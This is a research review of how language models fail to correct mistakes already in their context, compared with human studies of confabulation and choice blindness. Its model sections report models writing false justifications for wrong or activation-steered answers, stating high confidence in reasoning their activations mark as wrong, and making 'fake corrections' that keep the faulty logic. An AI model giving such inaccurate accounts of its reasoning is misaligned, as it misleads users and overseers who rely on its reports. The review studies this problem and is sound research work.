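Another test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the label can affect answers too. On maths tasks that Qwen had originally solved, it adopted a false claim as its final answer in 83% of trials when the claim was in its own reasoning, and in at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside. This result is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 76.7% accuracy in the main experiment, although the tasks and instructions differed. They report the comparison with the model's own reasoning only for Qwen.

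A model's activations may also contain information about an error that does not appear in its output. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' activations to tell right reasoning from wrong, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong reasoning (4.55 out of 5) as for right reasoning (4.87). However, the classifier may partly be detecting difficult questions, and Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors.

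### Recovering from errors in mid-solution

Models sometimes correct errors in their own turn without prompting. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a maths solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced one error into this opening, such as a wrong number or operation, and the original model continued from the altered text. They also had every model continue from faulty openings that Llama 3.1 405B had written. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on maths word problems.

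| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Silver and colleagues emphasize that even ordinary models can recover from errors. In one solution, Llama 3.3 70B used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then noticed that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated. Models also corrected some errors without mentioning them. After an inserted minus sign, Gemma 2 27B wrote in effect that 125 − 498 = 623, which is the correct sum for the addition the problem required. Still, all the ordinary models failed more often than not, and the smallest failed about nine times in ten. Only R1, a reasoning model, came close to its normal accuracy.

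Reasoning models did better still in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers took correct chains of thought from nine models, inserted a wrong step, a false fact or some other disruption, and had each model continue eight times. In most conditions, a majority of the continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. All the models had solved these problems before, so the problems were within their ability. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step or a false fact gained only about a point or less on logic tasks, since there was little left to fix.

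The models often responded to a disruption with doubt, in phrases such as "let me check". Rewriting their earlier reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content roughly halved the share of sentences that expressed doubt. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than the inserted errors did. A confident style may therefore make a model less likely to check its work, even when the text contains no new argument for a wrong answer.

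In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much weaker recovery. They began the models' reasoning with a complete wrong solution, written by a smaller model, instead of changing one step. Accuracy fell sharply in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy was still at most about half its normal level. Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

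A whole argument for a wrong answer may be harder to abandon than a single wrong step. Rationales entrenching errors could explain this, but so could the fact that a complete solution is longer, may contain several mistakes and includes the wrong answer. The models were also poor at spotting these wrong solutions when asked to judge them as separate texts, so part of the problem was finding the error.

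Large models almost always recognized a passage about an unrelated question when asked to judge it, but they often followed the same passage when it was in their own reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined 30 such failures by the largest model and found that in 28 it had continued in the style of the irrelevant passage. Since the passage did not address the question the model was asked, the model was not defending an answer to that question.

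Reasoning models also seem better at recovering from failures that nobody inserted. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they recovered from 40.8% of failures on a maths benchmark, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. But on one logic benchmark, the ordinary models recovered more often.

### Defending its work or failing to check it

The blind spot has two plausible explanations. A model may favour text that it takes to be its own. Or it may simply have learned to check text that comes from outside but to continue text that it wrote itself.

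Three studies found little evidence that models overlook errors because the errors are their own. Silver and colleagues found that most models recovered from errors in their own work about as often as from errors in another model's, and QwQ recovered far more often from its own. When von Recum and colleagues had models continue disrupted reasoning, the smallest model recovered on 65% of problems when continuing its own reasoning and 67% when continuing that of stronger models. Ni detected no difference between a model's own solution and the same solution quoted as someone else's.

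If the gap comes from habit, a cue such as "Wait" should be enough to start a check, and examples of self-correction in training should shrink the gap. Tsui found both effects. Habit would also explain why the gap appears on trivial questions, where the model has given no reasons that could entrench its error.

But models may still favour text that they merely believe to be theirs. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of opening appeared in the model's own turn, so the model may have treated both as its own work. A better test is to change only what the model is told about the author. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that its first answer came from another model, it stopped favouring that answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work at about 4.9 when told it was their own and 4.5 when told it was another's,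 whoever had really produced it. (People, too, are more critical of their own arguments when they think a stranger made them.)

A statement about authorship does not always have this effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that stating who wrote insecure code made little difference to how models rated it, though they were much more lenient when the code was in their own earlier turn. Habit is the better explanation for most of the blind spot, but a preference for work that seems to be the model's own may add to it.

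Labeling an answer as the model's own can make the model overlook an error even when the answer has no rationale. If a model corrects more errors when someone pastes its whole solution into a new message, removing the rationale cannot explain the improvement, because the rationale is still there. If someone pastes only the answer, the change of label may account for some of the improvement.

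## Why does a mistake already on the page shape the reasoning that follows?

A language model continues from the text in its context, so it is more likely to write text that fits a mistake already there. Models invent facts to support answers they have already given, and they reuse the methods of a failed attempt even when another model wrote it. But sometimes a model favours the wrong answer before it writes any reasoning. In that case, the reasoning may result from the error rather than cause it, and deleting the reasoning would do little to correct the answer.

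### Answering first and explaining afterwards

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each question was about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. A model can't reliably work out such answers in a single step, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the work. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

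Every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 10733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3577, which is actually 10731. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In checks like this, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for an early mistake that leads to others the model would not otherwise make. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is a reason for "No", even if no true reason exists.

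All the claims the models checked were false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would have scored well. That tendency could explain the results on prime numbers, where the wrong first answer was also "No", but it doesn't fit the results on senators and flights, where the models first answered "Yes" and then rejected the claims they had made to support that answer.

Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and most of the others. But a mistake within the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the flight that did not exist. These experiments show that models write false support for a wrong answer. They don't show whether that support makes the answer harder to correct, because the researchers checked the claims separately and never asked the models to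 review the whole answer.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

*From Architecture to Output* tests snowballing by changing the fact a model has committed to. Three newer models answered 200 obscure factual questions, and the researchers kept 111 answers that gave a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

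Yet the study attributes only one of the 111 errors to commitment. It does so only when inserting the right fact removes all the later errors and the model gives the right answer when asked afresh. The models gave the right answer afresh to only two of the 111 questions, so at most two errors could qualify.

Both results can be true because they concern different things. The fall in later errors shows that what a model writes next depends on the fact it has just stated, while the rule tests whether stating that fact stopped the model from giving an answer it knew. Suppose a model wrongly writes that a little-known bridge opened in 1931, and adds that the Depression delayed its construction. If someone changes the year to 1954, the model will probably not mention the Depression, even if it never knew when the bridge opened.

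Inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as inserting the right one. In the 97 cases where the model continued after both, 39% of answers had a later error with the new wrong fact and 45% with the right fact, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had selected these answers because they had further errors after the first mistake, so almost any change to the text might have reduced errors. The fall of 44 percentage points may therefore overstate the effect of commitment.

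Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose supporting claims their models could check, so an early answer could override what the models knew. On obscure facts, there was little knowledge to override. Correcting the first mistake can still remove the claims that depend on it, but a model that doesn't know the fact can't make that correction by itself.

### How errors multiply in longer work

Reasoning models often write several solutions to a problem within one chain of thought. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace each error in such chains to the earlier error most likely to have caused it. Correcting the original error slowed the appearance of new ones. Later solutions seldom corrected a wrong first solution, with a correction rate between 1% and 8%, calculated from the shares the paper reports for five models on two tests.

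They also interrupted Qwen3-8B with a message that it had made an error early on. When interrupted during its first solution, the model properly corrected 67% of these errors. In another 32% of cases it made a "fake correction", changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. When interrupted during later solutions, it made fake corrections in 64% of cases and refused in 31%, which leaves about 5% for real corrections. Entrenchment would produce this pattern, since more and more reasoning rests on the error. But the pattern might also arise because the error is further back in the text by then, or because the model has already reached an answer.

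Errors can lead to more errors even when no argument connects them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on tasks with many turns, models were less accurate at turn 100 when more errors had been inserted into their earlier turns. Among models that do not reason before answering, larger ones were no less affected. The paper suggests that this resembles in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern, in this case making mistakes, from examples in its context.

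*ASCENT* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on step-by-step medical diagnosis. The model formed a wrong impression in 275 cases and recovered in none of them. It did far better when the researchers gave it the correct earlier impression at each step. That comparison exaggerates the harm from the model's own mistakes, because a correct impression also gives it useful information about the case.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small reasoning model's errors often appeared early and spread through steps that each made sense given the one before. But an early mistake does not always lead to a wrong answer, since restarting from the same point sometimes led to the right one.

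### Beliefs that come before the reasoning

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked for this bias in two separate steps, when a model writes a rationale and when it uses that rationale to answer. The model's prior belief could affect which reasons it writes, how much its answer depends on them, or both.

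They measured belief by the probabilities a model gives the options when it answers without reasoning. They measured the belief's strength by entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all options are equally likely. With two options, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.29, while 0.60 and 0.40 give 0.97.

When Mistral 7B started out confident in one answer to a common-sense question, it tended to write a shorter rationale that argued for one option, with less discussion of the others. The rationale was also more likely to support the model's initial answer. When that answer was wrong, reasoning seldom changed it.

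The researchers then gave models rationales, written by another model, that supported a different answer from the one they favoured. On common-sense questions, OLMo 2 7B followed Mistral's rationale 50% of the time when its own belief was strong and 78% when it was weak. The other three comparisons showed the same tendency. Some of this resistance may have been sensible, since the test counted how often a model followed the rationale, whether or not the rationale was right.

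The evidence is correlational and comes from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it offers an alternative to entrenchment. A strong wrong belief could produce both a one-sided rationale and a failure to change the answer, and the two would then appear together even if the rationale had no effect. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model in Ni's replays corrected more errors when shown only its answer than when also shown its reasoning.

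### Reading and steering an answer in advance

Other researchers have looked for the model's answer in its activations before it starts reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five ordinary chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They used the method Tsui used for role labels, finding a direction from the difference between the average activations just before reasoning that led to "yes" and just before reasoning that led to "no". This direction predicted answers to new questions with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. It predicted less well on logic puzzles (0.69 to 0.88), the task where reasoning improved accuracy most.

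In most combinations, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most a fifth of the answers, so the models had seldom needed to write that reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a faulty argument for the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about whether sentences contained anachronisms.

The researchers next shifted the models' activations towards "yes" or "no" while the models were writing. This turned right answers into wrong ones more often than random shifts of the same size did. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify its new answer. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

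A language model classified the reasoning in a sample of 200 of these flipped answers. In 47, as in the Messi example, false premises led logically to the wrong answer. In 40, as in the limes example, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. In another 108, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow. Most of the arguments for the imposed answer were therefore incoherent.

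Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. A classifier predicted the decision from activations recorded before any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9. At the strongest setting, steering the activations reversed 11% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

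In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. After steering, it reasoned that since the user wanted the song and the available function was the volume control, it should set the volume to 100.

Steering experiments show that changing these activations can change both a model's answer and the reasons it writes, and that a model can justify a decision imposed on it. They do not show that reasoning has no effect on the answer when nobody interferes. In both studies, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so they may have changed the reasoning or the final answer directly instead of changing an early decision. A classifier that predicts tool use may also be detecting a feature of the question, such as whether a suitable tool exists, rather than a decision the model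 has made.

Results for reasoning models are mixed. Cox and colleagues found that steering had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. Neither study tested whether the reasons a model wrote after steering made its wrong answer harder to correct.

### Copying without an argument

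A model may also repeat a mistake because the text of the mistake is available to copy. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one of two tests, a model called a tool incorrectly, and the software added the failed call and an error message to the context. The probability of the failed call, among four candidate calls, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

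To find out why, Gumaan also measured the probability after a neutral message that did not indicate whether the call had worked. The change in log-probability then splits into two parts:

log p(after failure) − log p(before) = [log p(after neutral message) − log p(before)] + [log p(after failure) − log p(after neutral message)]

Part of the effect comes from having the failed call in the context, and the rest comes from learning that it failed. The first part accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing the call's exact text with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The models tested were tiny and a tool call is a short string, so copying may matter less when a larger model reviews a long argument.

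Mistakes that come without reasons also affect larger models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put mistakes into the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as a user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on maths and 40% on coding. The planted maths reply gave only the model's supposed answer, without reasoning. Smaller models' performance fell further as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

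A model's tendency to repeat what is in its context may depend partly on its architecture. Most language models use attention, so they can draw directly on any earlier token, while state-space models carry forward a compressed record of the text. *From Architecture to Output* compares the two kinds, trained on the same data, by planting false facts in the context, such as the wrong capital of a country. In the largest pair of models, the attention model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 trials and the state-space model in 566. The gap remained on facts that both models had learned. However, the examples in the prompt instructed the models to answer only from the text, so repeating a planted falsehood was partly a matter of following instructions.

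### Contextual drag

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether reasoning models can avoid the mistakes in a failed attempt when asked to check it first. They gave 11 models one or two wrong drafts and told them to verify each draft before writing a new solution. For comparison, the models attempted the same problems with no draft. The eight tasks covered maths, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle, and each model tried each question 16 times in each condition.

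The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task. The researchers used only problems that these models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The open-weight models typically lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on the maths problems, though a few lost much more. The table averages the reported accuracy of six models over four sets of competition maths problems.

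| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron 32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The frontier models lost only two or three points. They may be better at setting a bad draft aside, but the drafts also came from weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easy for them to spot. The researchers tested them only on maths, because of the cost. (The Gemini figures need some caution, since the published results for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are identical on one of the four sets.)

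Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, to test whether models were reusing the faulty reasoning. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 + 4) × 2 + 3, which makes 23. Changing the final plus to a minus gives an attempt one change away. A correct solution, 6 × 4 × (3 − 2), is further away.

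Attempts written after reading a wrong draft resembled that draft more than attempts written without it, so the models were reusing parts of its structure even when they did not copy it outright. Some of the difference may instead arise because attempts written without a draft were right more often, and right answers may resemble a wrong draft less than other wrong answers do.

Most of the drafts came from other models, so contextual drag doesn't depend on a model defending its own answer. Role labels can't fully explain it either, although they strongly affect whether models correct an error. But each draft contained both an answer and the reasoning for it, and no condition tested either alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the reasoning.

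A model's own drafts can also make it less accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its previous solution, whether or not that solution was correct, its accuracy gradually declined. Its accuracy steadily improved when the answer was instead chosen by majority vote among separate attempts, none of which could influence the next.

### Why spotting the error is not enough

A wrong draft can mislead models even when they are told it is wrong, so failing to notice the error can't be the only cause. Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft as incorrect and warned the models not to copy its answer. Accuracy still fell substantially on every task they report except general knowledge, and attempts at the Game of 24 still resembled the wrong drafts.

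When the Nemotron models had themselves judged the draft to be wrong, they largely recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B remained far less accurate, even after correctly rejecting the draft. These comparisons are rough because each model recognized errors on a different set of problems.

Cleaning the context helped, but not consistently. In one method, the model revised the draft before using it. In the other, it wrote a new strategy and filtered the draft, keeping only the steps that seemed correct and useful. On a graduate-level science test, Qwen3 32B scored 58% with no draft and 34% with a wrong one. Filtering the wrong draft brought the score back to 58%, but revising it lowered the score further, to 27%. On the code task, neither method restored the model's no-draft score. Both methods rely on the model to judge which steps are sound, and they at least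 double the computation.

Finally, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found an error in a draft. On one set of maths problems, its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. On the other three sets, it gained only two to seven percentage points and remained far below its accuracy without a draft. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts, so its accuracy after them fell.

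## Do people become surer of an error by giving reasons for it?

People sometimes become surer of an error by giving reasons for it, but giving reasons can also expose the error. In the most relevant experiments, researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions. Among people who did not notice, those who argued for the reversed answer moved further towards it than those who only acknowledged it, and the difference lasted at least a week. But people asked to argue may also have been more likely to notice the change. In an older study, writing down a reason for a factual answer did not make people more confident in it.

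### Explanations that miss the real cause

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient called P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to pick matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that gave this explanation had no information about the snow. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that does not describe the real cause of a choice.

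In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that healthy people often do the same. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

The effect of position appeared only in the overall pattern of choices, so Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell which shoppers had given a false reason. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that no research programme had continued this work, although it was among the most cited in the study of consciousness. They proposed to do so with a method they called choice blindness.

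### Defending a choice they never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants two photographs of women's faces in each of 15 rounds and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the other photograph instead.

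The researchers excluded two of the 120 participants who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Adding the swaps they picked out in an interview afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. Even participants who could look for as long as they liked at two clearly different faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later described the trick to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted it.

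Participants explained the swapped choices much as they explained their real ones. Raters who didn't know which choice each explanation was for found no difference in detail, emotion or expressed certainty. Some reasons could apply only to the substitute photograph, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked the dark hair of the woman in the substitute. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone mentioned a smile although the woman in the substitute looked solemn.

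So people sounded as sure of choices they had not made as of choices they had made. But they had to explain the choice in all these rounds, so the experiment can't show whether explaining it made them surer.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the two before asking them to taste their choice again and explain it. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, changed people's survey answers to those of the opposing political camp and asked them to discuss the issues. People noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

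### A false choice can become a real preference

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether secretly swapping people's choices affects what they choose later. Forty people chose between pairs of faces, and three times each person was handed the face they had rejected. They then chose again from the same pairs, with no swaps. People who had received the face they chose picked it again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they picked their original face 56.6% of the time, or 43.8% if they had not noticed the swap.

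People who didn't notice a swap may have had weaker preferences to begin with, so the 43.8% probably overstates the effect. The 56.6% avoids this problem because it includes the swaps people noticed.

The swap also gave people longer to look at the rejected face, which might have made them like it more. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they openly gave some participants the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. These participants still chose their original face 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who were secretly given the rejected face and explained "their" choice, so extra viewing time can't account for the gap.

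The gap could still come from participants believing they had chosen the face, or from having explained why. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who received a face through a trick also gave reasons for choosing it. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that a belief about one's choice matters. The researchers made an outcome people had wanted seem to follow from the wrong movement. This led people to reject the outcome, which changed their later preferences.

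### Arguing for a reversed opinion

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, separated the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the false choice. They ran the same experiment twice in Sweden, with 140 people and then 232. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement proposed that the state should take back control of elementary schools from local councils.

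The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to disagree. Participants read each statement aloud and described the answer shown. A randomly chosen half also explained why they held that opinion. The experimenter did not argue with them, and anyone could press a button to change an answer.

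Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They then rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again about a week later. The table shows how far their ratings had moved towards the false answer, calculated from the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments.

| Altered answers | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, after only acknowledging the answer | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
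| Corrected, after also arguing for an opinion | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Accepted, after only acknowledging the answer | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Accepted, after also arguing for an opinion | 30.3 points | 20.2 points |

When people accepted an altered answer, arguing for it increased the shift in their ratings by about half at first. After a week, the shift was nearly twice as large in those who had argued as in those who had not. In the two experiments, 73% and 67% of ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer a few minutes after people accepted an altered one, and 41% and 47% were after a week. For unaltered answers, the figures were between 11% and 17%.

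However, arguing may have affected which answers people accepted. In the first experiment, people who argued corrected 53% of the altered answers, while people who only acknowledged them corrected 44%. In the second experiment, the figures were 56% and 46%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but someone trying to defend an opinion could plausibly discover that they don't hold it.

If the extra corrections came from people whose views would have moved very little, the average shift among the others would rise even if arguing persuaded nobody. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Of every 100 altered answers, people accepted about 55 after acknowledging them and 45 after arguing. Suppose that the ten extra corrections all came from people who would not have moved at all. The average shift for the remaining 45 would then be about 24 points instead of 20, still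 well short of 30. (This assumes that arguing didn't also lead some people to accept answers they would otherwise have corrected.)

Across all the altered answers, including those that people corrected, arguing increased the immediate shift by only about three points in each experiment, and neither increase was statistically significant. Arguing therefore seems to have had two effects that partly cancelled out. It may have helped some people notice that an opinion wasn't theirs, while moving those who didn't notice further towards it.

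In the second experiment, people spent an average of 93 seconds giving their reasons. Speaking for longer made no detectable difference to how far people shifted towards the false answer if they had accepted it, but those who corrected it shifted slightly further when they took longer. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that these people had begun to build a case for the false answer before changing their minds, although the time measured also included making the correction.

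People who had originally been confident and held a strong opinion were the most likely to correct an altered answer. In the second experiment, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle, made more corrections, but people who said they were more involved in politics did not.

### Were people being irrational?

Strandberg and colleagues do not think so. Someone who believes they supported a policy ten minutes ago has some evidence that they support it now. Soon after accepting an altered answer, people had moved about halfway from their real answer to the false one, as they would if they gave equal weight to their memory and to what they saw on the screen. Finding good arguments for the opinion could then count as further evidence that they held it.

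People might also have wanted to be consistent with what they had said aloud to an experimenter. This public commitment could produce a larger shift even if they found their own arguments unconvincing. The design cannot separate these explanations.

It also measured how far people's opinions moved, not how confident they were in their new opinions. Older experiments do suggest that arguing can increase confidence. Strandberg and colleagues describe one from 1954, in which Janis and King had people argue for predictions such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued for a prediction moved closer to it than those who did not, and were more confident in their opinions. But the participants knew the researchers had assigned them the position, so they may have been responding to what the researchers seemed to want.

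### Do people really fail to notice?

The main criticism of choice blindness is that many people may notice that their choice was swapped and say nothing. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes a field study by Sagana and colleagues in which pedestrians picked a person from a line-up and the researchers then switched the person's identity. At first, 68.3% of the pedestrians did not report the change. In a questionnaire afterwards, only 39.8% of the pedestrians still showed no sign of having noticed, so about two fifths of those who first said nothing may have noticed.

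*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tests this criticism more thoroughly. In its first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers swapped the photographs in eight of them. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked at all the pairs and identified 84% of the swapped ones and wrongly selected 3% of the others. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported at the time.

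Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown. These people were not confabulating in the usual sense, because they knew the picture wasn't their choice. Many of the other participants had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error.

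The participants' pupils also widened after a swap, even one they did not report, which suggests surprise. Pärnamets and colleagues had found the same in 2023 but thought it reflected extra mental effort. Earlier, Johansson and colleagues cited unpublished recordings in which pupils did not widen after unnoticed swaps, so the evidence from pupils is mixed.

The memory test probably exaggerates how often people noticed at the time, because someone who remembered choosing one picture and explaining another could work out afterwards that a swap had occurred. And results for coloured photographs don't necessarily apply to the black-and-white faces in the original experiment. With such faces, a second group of 23 people identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly selected 9% of the pairs without swaps. But they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they *had*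 reported, so they had probably also forgotten some swaps they noticed but didn't report.

People are also harder to fool about things they know or care about. In an experiment the paper cites, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps.

This criticism weakens the claim that people are unaware of their own choices. It is a weaker explanation of why arguing increased the shift in political opinions, since both groups saw the same kind of altered answers and could correct them. Still, some participants may have noticed a change and gone along with it, and those who had argued aloud would have had more reason to stay consistent.

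Other evidence suggests that people's memories do change. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered people's answers to a questionnaire and later asked them to recall what they had answered. When people had accepted an alteration, they recalled an answer different from their original one 70% of the time, almost always in the direction of the alteration. For unaltered answers, they recalled a different answer only 19% of the time.

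Political effects also vary by country. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, unlike the Swedish election study. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for a while.

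Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not notice the alteration. They interpret this as a sign that people detected the change unconsciously. But people may instead have been less sure of those answers from the start, since they are more likely to miss a change to an answer they were unsure of. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people's original confidence averaged 56 and 58 out of 100 for answers whose alteration they later accepted, compared with 70 and 77 for those they corrected. Under either explanation, the result is no evidence that defending a false answer makes people unusually sure of it.

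### Does an explanation outlast its evidence?

A belief may also survive because someone has explained why it could be true. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave students two case histories of firefighters, which suggested either that risk-takers are better at the job or that they are worse. Some students explained in writing why this link might exist. The researchers then told them that both cases were made up.

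The students still believed in the relationship they had read about, and the results suggested that explaining it had helped the belief survive. The debriefing removed the evidence but didn't refute the explanation, so a student who had reasoned that firefighters must act quickly in danger still had that reason to think risk-takers do the job well. The reason may even have been a good one, but the student's mistake was to ignore how easily they could have explained the opposite relationship.

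Writing out reasons can also raise confidence in a decision. In *Exposition Effects on Decision Making* (Sieck and Yates, 1997), participants asked to write down their reasoning when making a choice were more confident in it than other participants were. They were also less affected by whether the problem described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Writing seems to have made them think more carefully, so at least some of the extra confidence may have been justified, though such problems have no correct answer to check it against.

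### A supporting reason adds little

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, used questions that had correct answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People are usually overconfident on such questions. When they say they are 90% sure, they are right only about 75% of the time, and when they say they are certain, they are right about 80% of the time.

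In the main experiment, 200 people answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then answered another 30, this time writing reasons after choosing each answer but before rating their confidence. One group wrote the best reason they could think of for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and another wrote one of each. This is close to a test of rationalization, because the reasons came after the answers.

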